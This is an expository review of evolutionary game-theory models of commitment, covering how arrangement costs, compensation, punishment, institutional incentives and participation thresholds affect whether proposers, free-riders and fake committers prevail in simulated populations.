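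Han and colleagues' method rules out lasting mixtures because it assumes that one strategy always takes over before the next mutation. This assumption is a fair approximation with 100 players and weak imitation (β = 0.1). In the example, a single proposer among FREE players takes over about once in six attempts, and a single FREE player among proposers does so about once in 8,400. In a larger population, or with stronger imitation, the mixture can last so long that the population practically never becomes uniform.

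Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues, in *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation*, used a method that allows mixtures of strategies, and they simulated 1,000 players. Honest proposers and FREE players coexisted stably for a wide range of costs and compensations, in roughly the proportions that the payoffs imply. In the example with 80% honest proposers and 20% FREE players, free-riding does little damage to cooperation, because only 4% of encounters are between two FREE players and all the others end in mutual cooperation.

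FREE players can even help sustain cooperation. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues compared agreements that cost nothing unless the responder accepts with agreements for which a proposer must pay in advance. Without FREE players, proposers took over the whole population under the first kind of agreement, and cooperation rose slightly, but defectors took over under the second. Judging by the payoffs, this is probably because a proposer who pays in advance loses ε on every defector, so she can't spread among them. But FREE players earn the same as defectors when nobody is proposing, so they can become common by chance. Once they make up more than ε/(b − c) of the population, or one third in the example, a proposer earns enough from them to cover what she loses to the defectors.

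Unconditional cooperators are a bigger threat to proposers than FREE players are. A C player earns 3 from proposers and 3 from other C players, while a COMP player earns 2.5 and 2 respectively, so C does better however common it is. Changing δ makes no difference, because C players never break an agreement. But once C players replace the proposers, nobody asks for agreements, and a defector of any kind earns 4 from each C player. Defectors then take over, and eventually proposers return, because they lose nothing when they meet D and profit from FREE. Han and colleagues found this cycle from proposers to cooperators to defectors and back even at parameter values where the population consisted of proposers most of the time.

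Although the example satisfies both conditions, the same calculation with 100 players and β = 0.1 gives a population that consists of proposers only 39% of the time. It consists of fake committers 29% of the time and plain defectors 19%, with C and FREE sharing the rest. Risk dominance compares only two strategies at a time, so it doesn't determine how long the winner will last when a third strategy can undermine it. In a population made up entirely of fake committers, nobody proposes anything and everyone simply defects, so their large share doesn't mean a large number of lies.

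### Cheap compared with what?

The inequality in Han and Lenaerts (2016), *A synergy of costly punishment and commitment in cooperation dilemmas*, compares the arrangement cost, ε, with b − c, the net benefit of mutual cooperation. Their statement that the arrangement cost must be "justified with respect to the cost of cooperation" could be misread as a comparison with c alone.

Suppose first that b is a fixed multiple of c. Dividing the condition by c gives

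ε/c < (2/3)(b/c − 1).

When a favour is worth four times what it costs, as in the example, arranging an agreement can cost up to twice as much as the favour. When the favour is worth ten times its cost, the limit is six times that cost, and when it is worth one and a half times its cost, the limit is a third of that cost. The limit equals the cost of the favour, c, only when the benefit, b, is 2.5 times c. If b/c is held fixed, raising c raises the limit, because b rises too.

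If b stays at 4 instead, a higher c leaves less to gain from cooperating. Raising c from 1 to 2 lowers the upper limit on ε from 2 to about 1.33 and raises the lower limit on δ from 1.75 to 2.75. Both changes make agreements harder to sustain. The summary wrongly implies the opposite in this case, because a given ε is smaller relative to a larger c.

Models with other rules have produced similar limits. In *Words are not Wind*, where players also have reputations, cooperation evolved almost wherever the net benefit (the benefit minus the cost of cooperating) exceeded the cost of arranging the agreement.

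The 2012 paper's own summary, that cooperation can emerge if the penalty is large enough compared to the arrangement cost, is also incomplete. The compensation has to cover c plus three quarters of the arrangement cost ε, so it can't be small even when ε is zero. When ε is above its ceiling, no compensation is large enough.

### Larger compensation and weaker enforcement

Han and colleagues found that once δ passed a threshold, increasing it further made almost no difference to how common proposers were. This is because δ appears in only two of the payoff matrix's 25 cells, those where COMP meets FAKE. A higher δ can drive out fake committers, but it doesn't reduce the payoffs of FREE players, who keep their agreements, C players, who would have cooperated anyway, or plain defectors, who never accept an agreement.

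In the example, the compensation δ = 2 is only just above the bound, so raising it still helps proposers. Doubling it to 4 increases their share of the time from 39% to 56%, but even an unlimited δ would bring them only to about 60%. Cutting the arrangement cost ε from 1 to 0.25 while leaving δ at 2 brings them to 76%. Both changes help proposers against fake committers, but a lower arrangement cost also slows down the C players who start the cycle. Han and colleagues therefore call the arrangement cost the essential parameter.

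A large δ is still useful where enforcement is unreliable. If a proposer can collect compensation only with probability p, she receives pδ on average, and the liar loses the same amount. The condition becomes

pδ > c + 3ε/4.

The proposer in the example must be able to collect at least 87.5% of the time when δ = 2, but only about 44% of the time when δ = 4. A clause with higher compensation that courts enforce half the time can therefore replace one with lower compensation that they always enforce.

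The model leaves out some limits on this substitution. A liar may be unable to pay a large sum, even if the verdict is certain. Nobody in the model defects by mistake, so an enormous penalty never falls on someone who meant well. The model also assumes that collecting compensation costs nothing beyond whatever part of ε goes towards it. A proposer who had to sue for her compensation of 2 might spend more than she recovered.

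Agreements still need some penalty or reward to sustain cooperation, though. In *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma*, players pay to join an agreement, can leave the game afterwards, and owe no compensation for breaking the agreement. Even a small joining cost reduced cooperation to almost nothing. Cooperation became widespread only when an outside institution paid players to keep their agreements, and if the institution rewarded only those who cooperated, the reward had to be about three quarters of the payoff from mutual cooperation.

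### Sharing the arrangement cost

FREE players do well because others pay for the agreements they keep. Han and colleagues therefore added a strategy called COMS, whose players ask the responder to pay half of ε and treat a refusal to pay as a refusal of the agreement. They also added versions of C, FAKE and FREE that will share the cost. The original versions won't, so COMS proposers don't play with them.

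In the example, a FREE player who refuses to share now earns 0 from a proposer instead of 3. One who agrees to share earns 2.5, exactly what the proposers earn from each other. Free-riding on the arrangement cost has stopped being profitable. When the population is evenly split between COMS and FREE players who share, the proposers earn b − c − ε/2 in every encounter and the FREE players earn it in only half of them, so COMS is ahead whenever this amount is positive. The conditions become

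ε < 2(b − c) and δ > c + ε/4.

When the two players split the cost of an agreement, the upper limit on ε rises from 2 to 6 in the example. Both can gain from the agreement at any ε below 6, so proposers in the model can now beat the defectors whenever an agreement is worth having. The lower limit on δ falls from 1.75 to 1.25, because fake committers who want to play also have to pay their half. Enforcement can therefore be less reliable. With δ = 2, a proposer needs to collect the compensation only 62.5% of the time.

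Cooperation near the new ceiling yields little, however. At ε = 5, two COMS players earn 0.5 each, compared with 3 if they could trust each other without an agreement. How often a population cooperates is therefore a poor guide to how well off it is. Unconditional cooperators who agree to share also remain a threat, since they earn as much as the proposers do when they meet COMS players, and the full 3 when they meet each other.

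Han and colleagues found that COMP did slightly better than COMS when agreements were almost free, because COMS's request for a contribution drove away some partners who would have kept a free agreement. They also suggested that COMP might benefit from its generosity if players had reputations, which the model doesn't include.

### Agreements compared with punishment

A more familiar way to deal with defectors is to punish them afterwards, which is called costly punishment in evolutionary models. The punisher cooperates with everyone and doesn't propose commitments. When a partner defects, she gives up ε of her own payoff to reduce the defector's by δ.

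With the numbers of the example, this fails. A punisher who meets a defector loses 1 by cooperating and another 1 by punishing, while the defector gains 4 and loses 2. If half the population punishes and half defects, the punishers average 0.5 and the defectors average 1. According to Han and Lenaerts, punishers are risk-dominant over all three kinds of defector only if

δ > ε + 2c,

which is 3 in the example, compared with 1.75 for an agreement.

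Much of the difference arises because compensation makes the fake committer poorer and the proposer richer, whereas a fine only makes the defector poorer. If fake committers paid their δ to nobody, the floor for agreements would double to 2c + 3ε/2, or 3.5, higher than the floor for punishment. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues tried such a rule, under which a defector forfeits a deposit to an institution, and found results similar to those with compensation. The largest deposit in their simulations was eight times the cost of cooperating, well above the doubled floor. Agreements have another advantage over punishment. A plain defector identifies himself by refusing the proposal, so the proposer doesn't lose c by cooperating with him.

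Han and colleagues estimated that in a game with b = 2, c = 1 and a very low ε of about 0.05, punishment needed a δ of about 14 to produce as much cooperation as agreements did.

But punishment can work however high ε is. If ε is 2.5 in the example, FREE players beat proposers whatever the compensation. Punishers can still succeed if δ is above 4.5, because they punish a FREE player for defecting when no agreement exists. Han and colleagues found that at high values of ε and δ, punishment produced more cooperation than agreements.

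Setting the same ε for both is also a slightly odd comparison. A proposer pays for every agreement, including those that both sides keep, while a punisher pays only when someone defects. In a population where everybody cooperates, punishers earn 3 each and proposers 2.5. On the other hand, punishers in these models target only defectors, whereas real people sometimes punish cooperators too. Han and Lenaerts call this antisocial punishment and leave it out of their model. Agreements are less open to this abuse, since only someone who has accepted an agreement can owe anything under it.

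Punishment works only if the fine is large relative to what the punisher pays, and agreements are vulnerable to FREE players. Han and Lenaerts combined the two approaches so that each could make up for the other's weakness. Their combined strategy proposes an agreement with probability q and otherwise relies on punishment. When ε and δ are the same for both, it is risk-dominant over FAKE if

δ > ε + 2c/(1 + q) − q²ε/(2(1 + q)).

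This is the condition for punishment at q = 0 and for agreements at q = 1. The δ needed to deal with fake committers falls as q rises. In the example, a player who proposes half the time needs a δ above 2.25.

When δ is large, FREE players are a reason to propose less often. If q is below 1, the player sometimes punishes, and with a high enough δ it can defeat FREE players at any arrangement cost. In the example with ε = 2.5 and δ = 10, a strategy that proposes in up to about 85% of its encounters is risk-dominant over all three kinds of defector, while one that always proposes loses to FREE.

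Han and Lenaerts simulated the game with b = 2, c = 1 and ε = 0.75, an ε just above the ceiling of about 0.67 for agreements alone. At each of three values of δ, from 5 to 15, the combined strategy was more common over a wide range of q than either of its components would have been. Across other parameter values, it was sometimes more than twice as common as the better of the two. The gain was greatest when ε was high. The best q fell as δ rose, because heavy fines make punishment more effective but do little more for agreements.

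### Proposers who break their own agreements

In the five-strategy model, only responders lie. Han and colleagues left out proposers who then defect, partly to keep the presentation simple and partly because at least one of the five strategies dominates them, meaning it never does worse and sometimes does better.

In 2012 they named plain defectors as the dominant strategy, which is true in their numerical example from that year, where the penalty was 4 and the benefit only 2, but not in general. With the numbers used here, a false proposer who meets a FREE player pays 1 to arrange the agreement, gains 4 when he cooperates, and owes him 2 in compensation, which leaves her with 1. A plain defector gets 0 from the same player.

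Only the honest strategy reliably beats the false proposer. Both pay the same arrangement cost. Keeping the agreement then costs c, and breaking it against a partner who keeps it costs δ, so the honest strategy does better if δ is greater than c. The table compares the two strategies in the example.

| Partner | Honest proposer earns | False proposer earns |
|---|---|---|
| COMP | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 2 | 1 |
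| D | 0 | 0 |
| FAKE | 0 | −1 |
| FREE | 2 | 1 |

Any δ that satisfies the condition against fake committers is above c, so leaving out false proposers doesn't change the conclusions about successful agreements. This argument requires proposers to be liable in the same way as responders. That assumption is explicit in the 2012 model and implicit in the 2013 model, where C players accept proposals knowing they will be compensated if someone exploits them. If only responders owed compensation, a false proposer would earn 3 from a FREE player, while an honest one would still earn 2. Weak enforcement creates the same problem, because a proposer who expects to pay only with probability p has an incentive to lie to honest partners whenever pδ is below c.

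The model by Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues includes proposers who defect, along with every other combination of proposing, accepting and acting. These false proposers were among the defectors that could take over when the compensation was too low, which fits the dominance argument.

Han and colleagues left lying proposers out of their 2013 model, for a reason that holds only when breaking an agreement leaves the proposer worse off than keeping it. The model is therefore neither a study of such proposers nor evidence that they disappear. Its figures for fake committers don't measure how often proposers would lie if nobody enforced their promises.

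## Theory: what happens when responders refuse

In the 2013 model by Han and colleagues, a plain defector turns down a proposer's offer, so the two don't play and neither gains or loses anything. The refusal protects the proposer from exploitation. But a responder could also refuse because he doubts an honest offer, and then both players miss a chance to cooperate. The effect of a refusal therefore depends on the responder's reasons and on what the players do next.

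### Refusal without distrust

Plain defectors in this model refuse proposals so that they won't owe compensation, not because they doubt the proposer, who always keeps her agreements. But they get 0 by refusing. In the running example, a favour costs 1 and brings the partner 4, and the compensation is 2. A responder who accepted would get 2 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the compensation were above 4, refusing would be better than accepting and defecting, but accepting and cooperating would still bring 3.

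A selfish responder who worked this out would never refuse. The model's defectors, however, follow a fixed strategy rather than reasoning about it, and a strategy of refusing offers doesn't lower their payoff as long as nobody makes them one. Since nobody else in the model refuses, a refusal reliably identifies a defector.

Doubt about the proposer is a weak reason to refuse if the proposer, like the responder, owes compensation for cheating. In the example, a responder who cooperates with a cheating proposer loses 1 but is owed 2, so if she collects at least half the time, she does no worse on average than if she had refused. Distrust therefore matters most where compensation is small, uncertain or absent.

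### Responders who doubt an honest offer

Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The evolution of trust as a cognitive shortcut in repeated interactions*, distinguish trust from cooperation, which models often treat as the same thing. They define trust as no longer giving up payoff to check what a partner does. Their players meet repeatedly and make no commitment proposals, but the definition is useful here too. A proposer who insists on giving up payoff to make an agreement with an honest partner is arguably showing distrust, but a plain defector who refuses an agreement isn't, because he would defect however reliable his partner was.

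Of the models discussed here, *Words are not Wind* comes closest to including a responder who doubts an honest offer. It has no separate proposer and no compensation. Two players make an agreement only if both are willing, and each then pays an arrangement cost. Cautious players are willing only if they think well of the partner, based on his behavior in earlier agreements. They sometimes misperceive that behavior, so they occasionally refuse an honest partner. The researchers call this a mistake because the cautious player loses a profitable deal.

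Suppose the strangers play under these rules and an agreement costs each of them 1. Two players who keep it earn 2 each, and a player whose partner breaks it loses 2. If cautious players misjudge 5% of their partners, two honest ones will fail to agree about 10% of the time, since either can refuse. Someone who accepts everybody never turns away an honest partner but is exploited by every fake committer. When everyone else accepts all offers, the cautious player does better exactly when the share of fake committers is larger than her error rate, here 5%.

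This helps explain why distrust doesn't take over in the simulations. When nearly everyone is honest, players who accept all offers do better than cautious ones. Fake committers then exploit the trusting players, which gives cautious players the advantage again.

Distrust can also perpetuate itself. If all players are cautious and think badly of someone, she never enters another agreement and can't restore her reputation. The researchers assumed that everybody starts out trusting. They also examined an extreme case in which every player willing to commit eventually loses everyone's trust unless somebody in the population accepts all offers. Cautious players then can't cooperate with each other. An honest player would lose everyone's trust only if every observer misjudged her at the same time, which is practically impossible with 50 observers.

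### Playing on after a refusal

In some models the players still play the game after a refusal. The table shows what happens in the strangers' game, with the proposer's payoff first and any arrangement cost left out.

| After a refusal, the proposer | Responder defects | Responder cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| does not play | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| defects | 0, 0 | 4, −1 |
| cooperates | −1, 4 | 3, 3 |

Letting the game go ahead after a refusal makes no difference to the five-strategy model if proposers always defect in that case, because defecting protects a proposer against a defector as well as not playing does. It matters if some proposers cooperate anyway, because a defector can then exploit them by refusing. He gets 4, more than the 3 he would get by accepting and keeping the agreement.

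If an honest responder refuses out of doubt and the proposer then leaves or defects, each misses out on a payoff of 3. If the responder still cooperates after refusing, she risks losing 1 to a proposer who would have cooperated under an agreement.

Not playing is better than defecting if mutual defection harms the players, or if they have something better to do with their time. In a group, though, calling off the game also hurts the members who accepted. *Avoiding or restricting defectors in public goods games* (2015) concludes that restricting what free-riders can take becomes better for everyone than calling off the game as the cost of restriction falls.

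### Why proposers may need free-riders

Refusals do more damage when the proposer has already paid for the agreement. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues compared two payment rules, and under one of them the proposer pays before she gets an answer. In their model, the players still play the game after a refusal, and there are ten strategies. Eight of them differ in whether the player proposes agreements or only accepts them, whether she cooperates when there is an agreement, and whether she cooperates when there is none. The other two refuse all agreements and either cooperate or defect.

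The researchers started with populations in which all 1,000 players used the same strategy, replaced 1% of them with players who used another strategy, and let the players imitate one another until the population stabilized. They repeated each test at least 100 times. If two strategies settled into a stable mixture, they added that mixture to the list of possible populations and tested whether the remaining strategies could invade it. They used the results to calculate which populations would persist in the long run and how often each would occur.

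The most important mixture consisted of honest proposers and agreement free-riders (FREE). In the running example, payment in advance reduces the share of proposers in this mixture from 80% to two thirds, because two proposers who meet now both pay the full arrangement cost. Everyone's average payoff falls from 2.4 to 2, and the share of encounters between two free-riders, who defect, rises from 4% to 11%.

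Without free-riders, proposers lost to plain defectors only if they had to pay in advance. In the example, such a proposer loses 1 on every defector who refuses and earns 2 from every other proposer, so proposers do better than defectors only if they make up more than a third of the population. Defectors can still replace proposers who are already established. A proposer who also cooperates without an agreement earns just as much while everybody agrees, so such players can become common by chance. Defectors can then refuse their offers and exploit them. The few proposers who appear later can't spread again, because there are no free-riders to accept their offers.

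The researchers also calculated how a very large population of proposers, free-riders and plain defectors would develop with an arrangement cost of 0.25 and a compensation of 4. With payment after acceptance, only the mixture of proposers and free-riders was stable. With payment in advance, universal defection was stable as well, and the outcome depended on the starting proportions. (If the same pair plays about ten rounds under one agreement, the advance payment matters much less, and proposers do better without free-riders.)

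### Guessing what a partner intends

A proposer who can tell in advance who will accept doesn't waste money on refusals. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues suggest that she might ask, if asking costs next to nothing, or recognise the partner's intention in some other way. Free-riders are then no longer needed to keep defectors out. But she still can't be sure that a partner who accepts will cooperate, since fake committers accept too.

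In *Synergy between intention recognition and commitments in cooperation dilemmas* (Han, Santos and colleagues, 2015), it is the proposer who is unsure whether her partner will cooperate. She first predicts what he intends to do. If her confidence in the prediction is above a threshold, she acts on it without an agreement, cooperating if she expects him to cooperate and defecting if she expects him to defect. Otherwise she proposes an agreement, and she refuses to play if he turns it down.

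Her confidence in a prediction is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and the probability that she is right is proportional to it. If that probability equals her confidence and the threshold is 0.8, she proposes an agreement in 80% of encounters and relies on her prediction in the rest, where she is right 90% of the time on average. With a threshold of zero, she would never propose, and her predictions would be no better than a coin toss.

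An intermediate threshold generally worked best. Too low a threshold let defectors and free-riders exploit the player's bad guesses, while too high a threshold made her pay for agreements she didn't need. Predicting intentions helped most when agreements were expensive or compensation was low, conditions in which players who always propose do badly. Part of the reason is probably that a free-rider, who defects unless someone offers him an agreement, gets fewer offers from a proposer who recognises this. The advantage disappeared when predictions were too inaccurate or agreements too expensive.

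The researchers mention another reason not to propose every time, although it isn't part of their model. Asking for a promise from someone whose intentions are already clear can suggest distrust and provoke a bad reaction.

### Paying players to accept

A third party can make accepting an agreement more attractive. *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation* (Han, 2022) models two players who each decide whether to join an agreement, which forms only if both join. If it forms, they split its cost, ε. They then play the game either way. A strategy specifies whether to join, whether to cooperate if there is an agreement and whether to cooperate if there isn't, so there are eight possible strategies.

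An institution has a budget of u per player. It can reward players who keep agreements or fine those who break them, and each unit it spends raises or lowers a player's payoff by one unit. It can also set aside part of the budget to reward players who are willing to join an agreement, even if their partner refuses.

Suppose first that the whole budget is spent on rewards for compliance or on fines. A player who joins and keeps agreements but otherwise defects is then risk-dominant over players who break agreements if u is greater than c. To be risk-dominant over defectors who refuse, she also needs the cost of the agreement to be low enough. Han derived the limits in the first two rows of the table, and those in the other two rows follow from the same payoffs. The last column uses the values from Han's simulations, b = 2 and c = 1, with a budget of 2.

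| How the institution uses its budget | Upper limit on ε | Example |
|---|---|---|
| All on fines | 2(b − c) | 2 |
| All on rewards for compliance | 2(b − c) + 2u | 6 |
| 40% on participation, 60% on fines | 2(b − c) + 1.6u | 5.2 |
| 40% on participation, 60% on rewards for compliance | 2(b − c) + 2.8u | 7.6 |

Fines from an institution do not change the first limit, because a player who refuses every agreement never pays a fine. Rewards give players a reason to join an agreement as well as to comply with it. In the simulations, rewards usually produced more cooperation than fines, except when the budget and the cost of the agreement were both low.

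Even with equal budgets, if everyone keeps agreements, an institution that gives rewards pays out 2 per player in every game, while one that relies on fines pays out nothing. Han acknowledges that rewards may cost more when compliance is common. Rewards can also sustain wasteful agreements. At ε = 5, each player pays 2.5 for an agreement that brings a gain of 1 from cooperation, and joins only because of the reward.

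Rewarding participation makes up for much of the weakness of fines, as the table shows. Han found that it improved cooperation under both systems, especially under fines. The best share of the budget to spend on these rewards increased with the cost of the agreement. But if the institution spends too much on participation, too little is left to make players comply, and fake committers take over. The part left for compliance has to exceed c, so with a budget of 2 and a c of 1, less than half can go towards participation.

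### When mistaken refusals help

Han also let players make mistakes when deciding whether to join, so that a willing player sometimes refused and an unwilling one sometimes accepted. Cooperation rose slightly as these mistakes became more frequent, even though two honest players who miss an agreement both defect.

Some players are willing to make an agreement but cooperate even without one. If nobody makes mistakes, these unconditional cooperators earn as much among other willing players as conditional cooperators, who cooperate only under an agreement. Unconditional cooperators can therefore become common by chance, and defectors who refuse agreements can then exploit them. If each player mistakenly refuses 10% of the time, two willing players fail to reach an agreement 19% of the time. The unconditional cooperator then still gives up 1 to cooperate and the conditional cooperator doesn't,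 so the conditional cooperator earns an average of 0.19 more per encounter. Conditional cooperation can be evolutionarily stable with such mistakes, although none of the eight strategies can be without them. Mistakes in the game itself had hardly any effect.

A mistaken refusal has the same immediate effect as unfounded distrust, because in both cases an honest player turns down an honest partner. Han's result therefore suggests that a little unfounded distrust need not destroy cooperation, and might even help by making players who cooperate without an agreement worse off. The comparison is limited because Han's players refuse at random, whereas a distrustful player may keep refusing the same people.

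### Leaving after committing

Players may also accept first and withdraw later. In *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma*, they can leave at the second stage whether or not they have a commitment. If either leaves, both get an exit payoff between 0 (mutual defection) and 1 (mutual cooperation). Players who have formed a commitment pay its cost even if they leave.

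The right to leave made players somewhat more willing to commit, especially when commitments were expensive. This effect disappeared when the exit payoff was so high that the game was no longer attractive. But the additional commitments didn't lead to cooperation. Most players left, and more left when the exit payoff was higher.

In the 2013 model, the compensation makes plain defectors refuse, so a proposer learns something about her partner before she plays. Here, breaking a commitment carries no extra penalty, so defectors can join too, and a player deciding whether to leave still doesn't know what her partner will do. Leaving guarantees her the exit payoff, but it doesn't help her find an honest partner.

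An institution can restore cooperation by rewarding players who keep their commitments, but it has to decide whether a player who leaves has kept hers. Suppose the exit payoff is 0.8, the commitment costs each player 0.1 and the reward is 0.5. A committed player who cooperates gets 1.4 if her partner also cooperates and loses 0.6 if he defects. Under a strict rule that rewards only cooperation, she would get 0.7 by leaving, so she should stay and cooperate if she is more than 65% sure that a partner who stays will cooperate. A flexible rule, which also rewards players who leave, raises her payoff from leaving to 1.2, so she would have to be more than 90% sure.

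In the simulations, the strict rule produced more cooperation, and under the flexible rule many players joined, left and collected the reward. But the flexible rule often made the population better off when the exit payoff was high and the budget small. At an exit payoff of 0.8, two players who leave each get only 0.2 less than if both had cooperated, and 0.8 more than if both had defected. When commitments became more expensive, the strict rule gave higher welfare over a wider range of exit payoffs. At very high costs, the population could lose overall under either rule, even though most players cooperated.

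## Theory: groups in which only some members commit

With two players, a responder either accepts a commitment proposal or refuses it. In a larger group, some members may accept while others refuse, so the proposer has to decide how many acceptances are enough for the joint project to go ahead. If it does, those who refused usually benefit too.

In the earlier public goods game, with five players, contributions of 1 and a multiplier of 3, four members who commit and contribute earn 1.4 each, while a fifth who refuses earns 2.4. Each player would therefore prefer the others to make an agreement without them. *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods* describes this as moving the social dilemma to a higher level, from the decision to contribute to the decision to join.

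Treaties often deal with the problem by requiring a minimum number of members. For example, the Montreal Protocol, which restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, would take effect in January 1989 at the earliest, and only once at least eleven members had ratified it (*Article 16*, United Nations Environment Programme). They also had to account for at least two thirds of the world's estimated consumption of the chemicals in 1986. A country could therefore ratify without the risk of being one of only a few to bear the cost. In the game-theoretic model of *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2009), countries choose such a minimum themselves, and only some of them sign the resulting treaty.

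### Proposers with a participation threshold

*Evolution of Commitment and Level of Participation in Public Goods Games* (Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, 2017) gives each proposer a participation threshold, F. A player with the strategy COMP_F proposes an agreement but takes part only if at least F members of the group, including the proposer, commit to contribute. In a group of five there are five such strategies, one for each value of F. The model also includes four strategies from the two-player model: unconditional cooperators (C), plain defectors (D), fake committers (FAKE) and agreement free-riders (FREE).

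If nobody proposes an agreement, the group plays the ordinary public goods game. If somebody does but fewer than F members commit, there is no game and everyone gets 0. If at least F commit, the group plays the game and the proposers split the arrangement cost ε equally. Each member who committed but doesn't contribute then pays compensation δ, which the proposers also split.

The table gives the payoffs in a group of k proposers and N − k players of one other type. The examples assume four proposers, an arrangement cost of 0.25 and compensation of 2.

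| Other members | Each proposer earns | Each other member earns | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| C or FREE | rc − c − ε/k | rc − c | 1.94 and 2 |
| FAKE | krc/N − c − ε/k + (N − k)δ/k | krc/N − δ | 1.84 and 0.4 |
| D, if k is at least F | krc/N − c − ε/k | krc/N | 1.34 and 2.4 |
| D, if k is below F | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 |

The threshold matters only when there are refusers in the group, because all the other types commit when someone asks them to.

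### Limits on the arrangement cost and the compensation

In larger groups, the test for risk dominance gives equal weight to each possible number of proposers from one to N. This is equivalent to averaging over every possible split of the population, rather than using only an even split.

Against FREE, proposers earn (r − 1)c in each of these groups, before the arrangement cost. FREE players earn the same except when there is no proposer. The proposers' advantage is therefore (r − 1)c in total, and out of it they have to pay ε when there is one proposer, ε/2 each when there are two, and so on. Writing H(N) for the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, they come out ahead if

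ε < (r − 1)c / H(N).

With five players H(N) is about 2.28, so the limit in the example is 0.88.

Against plain defectors, the result depends on F. A group made up entirely of proposers gives each of them (r − 1)c, or 2 in the example, while a group of defectors earns nothing. But in every mixed group that goes ahead, a proposer is behind the refusers by her contribution of 1. If she insists on all five members, no mixed group goes ahead and her lead is 2. If she accepts four, the lead shrinks to 1, and if she accepts three, it disappears. Once the arrangement cost is included, the condition is

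ε < (r + F − N − 1)c / (H(N) − H(F − 1)).

The next table shows both upper limits on ε for a group of five with c = 1. A dash means that proposers can't be risk-dominant over refusers even if agreements are free.

| Multiplier r | Limit set by FREE | Limit set by D, F = 3 | F = 4 | F = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.31 | 1.28 | 4.44 | 15 |
| 3 | 0.88 | – | 2.22 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.44 | – | – | 5 |

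A harsher dilemma (a lower r) thus requires more committed members. Three of five are enough when r is 4, but a proposer has to insist on all five when r is 2. A proposer who is willing to contribute alone (F = 1) never beats the refusers, because r is always below N in a social dilemma.

If three of five players contribute at r = 3, each contributor still makes a profit of 0.8 before the arrangement cost, but each of the two refusers earns 1.8. Players in these models copy whoever earns more, so if a proposer goes ahead whenever she expects to gain, others may copy the refusers instead of her.

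The condition against fake committers is

δ > ((N − r)c + H(N)ε) / (N × H(N − 1)).

For N = 2, the three conditions reduce to the pairwise bounds. In the group of five with ε = 0.25, the compensation δ only has to exceed about 0.25, partly because a proposer collects it from every fake committer in the group. One proposer among four fake committers receives 4δ.

Such a small sum would still leave lying profitable, though. With δ = 0.25, a single fake committer among four proposers earns 2.15, while each proposer earns 1.4. Had the liar contributed, she would have earned 2. Lying to four honest partners is unprofitable only when δ is above c(1 − r/N), or 0.4 here. Proposers can meet the condition at a lower δ because they earn so much in groups without liars. In pairs, any compensation that meets the condition also makes keeping the promise more profitable than breaking it. Han and colleagues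 mostly simulated compensation of 2 or more, well above both figures.

Proposers find it harder to beat FREE players in larger groups if r stays the same. With r = 3, the limit on ε falls from 0.88 in a group of five to 0.39 in a group of 100, because somebody else is more likely to propose. *Avoiding or restricting defectors in public goods games* states that this limit rises with group size, but it does so only if r also grows quickly enough. If both double, to ten players and r = 6, the limit rises to 1.71. Han and colleagues calculate that in very large groups r has to grow at least as fast as the logarithm of N for proposers to succeed at any fixed arrangement cost.

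### The best threshold

Requiring every member to commit is the surest way to beat refusers, but it also lets a single refuser stop the project. Proposers can therefore earn more by requiring fewer commitments. Suppose that 30% of the population are proposers and the rest are plain defectors, with r = 3 and ε = 0.25. A proposer who needs all five members finds four other proposers less than 1% of the time, and earns 0.016 per encounter on average. One who needs four members gets her project started 8% of the time and earns 0.117. The defectors then earn 0.019, because they only occasionally end up in a group with four proposers.

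Once nearly everyone proposes, the higher threshold protects proposers better. A lone refuser among proposers with F = 4 gets 2.4, more than the 1.95 those proposers earn among themselves, but a lone refuser among proposers with F = 5 gets nothing. A lower threshold thus helps proposers spread when they are rare but lets refusers gain an advantage when proposers are common.

In simulations with 100 players in groups of five, Han and colleagues found that the most frequent threshold was usually intermediate. It rose as r fell and as the cost ε increased. At r = 3 and ε = 0.25 it was four, so a proposer did best to go ahead if at least three others committed. The effect of ε is consistent with the formulas, in which a rising ε rules out low thresholds first. The amount of compensation hardly affected the best threshold.

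At r = 4, ε = 0.25 and δ = 2, the population spent about two thirds of its time as proposers of some kind, 16% each as unconditional cooperators and plain defectors, and almost none as fake committers or FREE players. The cycle from the two-player model reappeared, but only proposers with a high enough threshold could replace the defectors.

The researchers also compared their results with two experiments on people, one of which used refundable deposits. Neither had an arrangement cost, so these experiments can't test the limits on ε.

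### Agreements that cover several rounds

A group may agree to contribute repeatedly, then discover after the first round that some members have broken their word. The proposers can claim compensation and end the agreement, or continue despite the broken promises. Han and colleagues had them continue only if the number of members who actually contribute reaches a second threshold.

Contributors can be better off continuing the agreement even when one member lies. In the group of five with r = 3, each of the four contributors still earns 1.4 per round, compared with 0 once the agreement ends. But the liar earns 2.4, so her lead over them grows every round the agreement continues.

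In the simulations, the best proposers were stricter about contributions in longer agreements. At r = 3 and ε = 0.25, they required four commitments before starting. They could then accept fewer than four contributors if the agreement covered under ten rounds, and needed to require four only if it covered more than about 40.

This is weaker evidence than the results on F, because the average second threshold mostly stayed between 3.05 and 3.3, close to the average of 3 that five equally successful thresholds would have given. The payoffs are also hard to reconcile with the description of the model. Proposers who tolerate a liar are supposed to forgo compensation, but the paper assigns them the same payoffs as in the single-round game, which include compensation.

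### Calling off the project or restricting access

*Avoiding or restricting defectors in public goods games* compares two strategies, AVOID and RESTRICT. AVOID players go ahead only if everyone commits. RESTRICT players always go ahead, but if anyone refuses to commit, they split an additional cost to restrict the refusers' access to the good. Each refuser then receives only a fraction ψ of what a committed member receives.

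Suppose four RESTRICT players meet one refuser, with r = 3, an arrangement cost of 0.25, a restriction cost of 0.5 and ψ = 0.25. The pool is worth 12, of which each committed player gets 2.82 and the refuser gets 0.71. After paying their contribution and share of the costs, the RESTRICT players keep 1.64 each. Without the restriction they would have earned less than the refuser, and under AVOID all five would have earned nothing.

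With these parameters, the simulated population spent 70% of its time as RESTRICT players. When proposers used AVOID instead, it spent 64% of its time as AVOID players. If refusers kept half of a full share (ψ = 0.5), the RESTRICT figure dropped to 36%. According to the paper's formula, the break-even point is a ψ of about one third.

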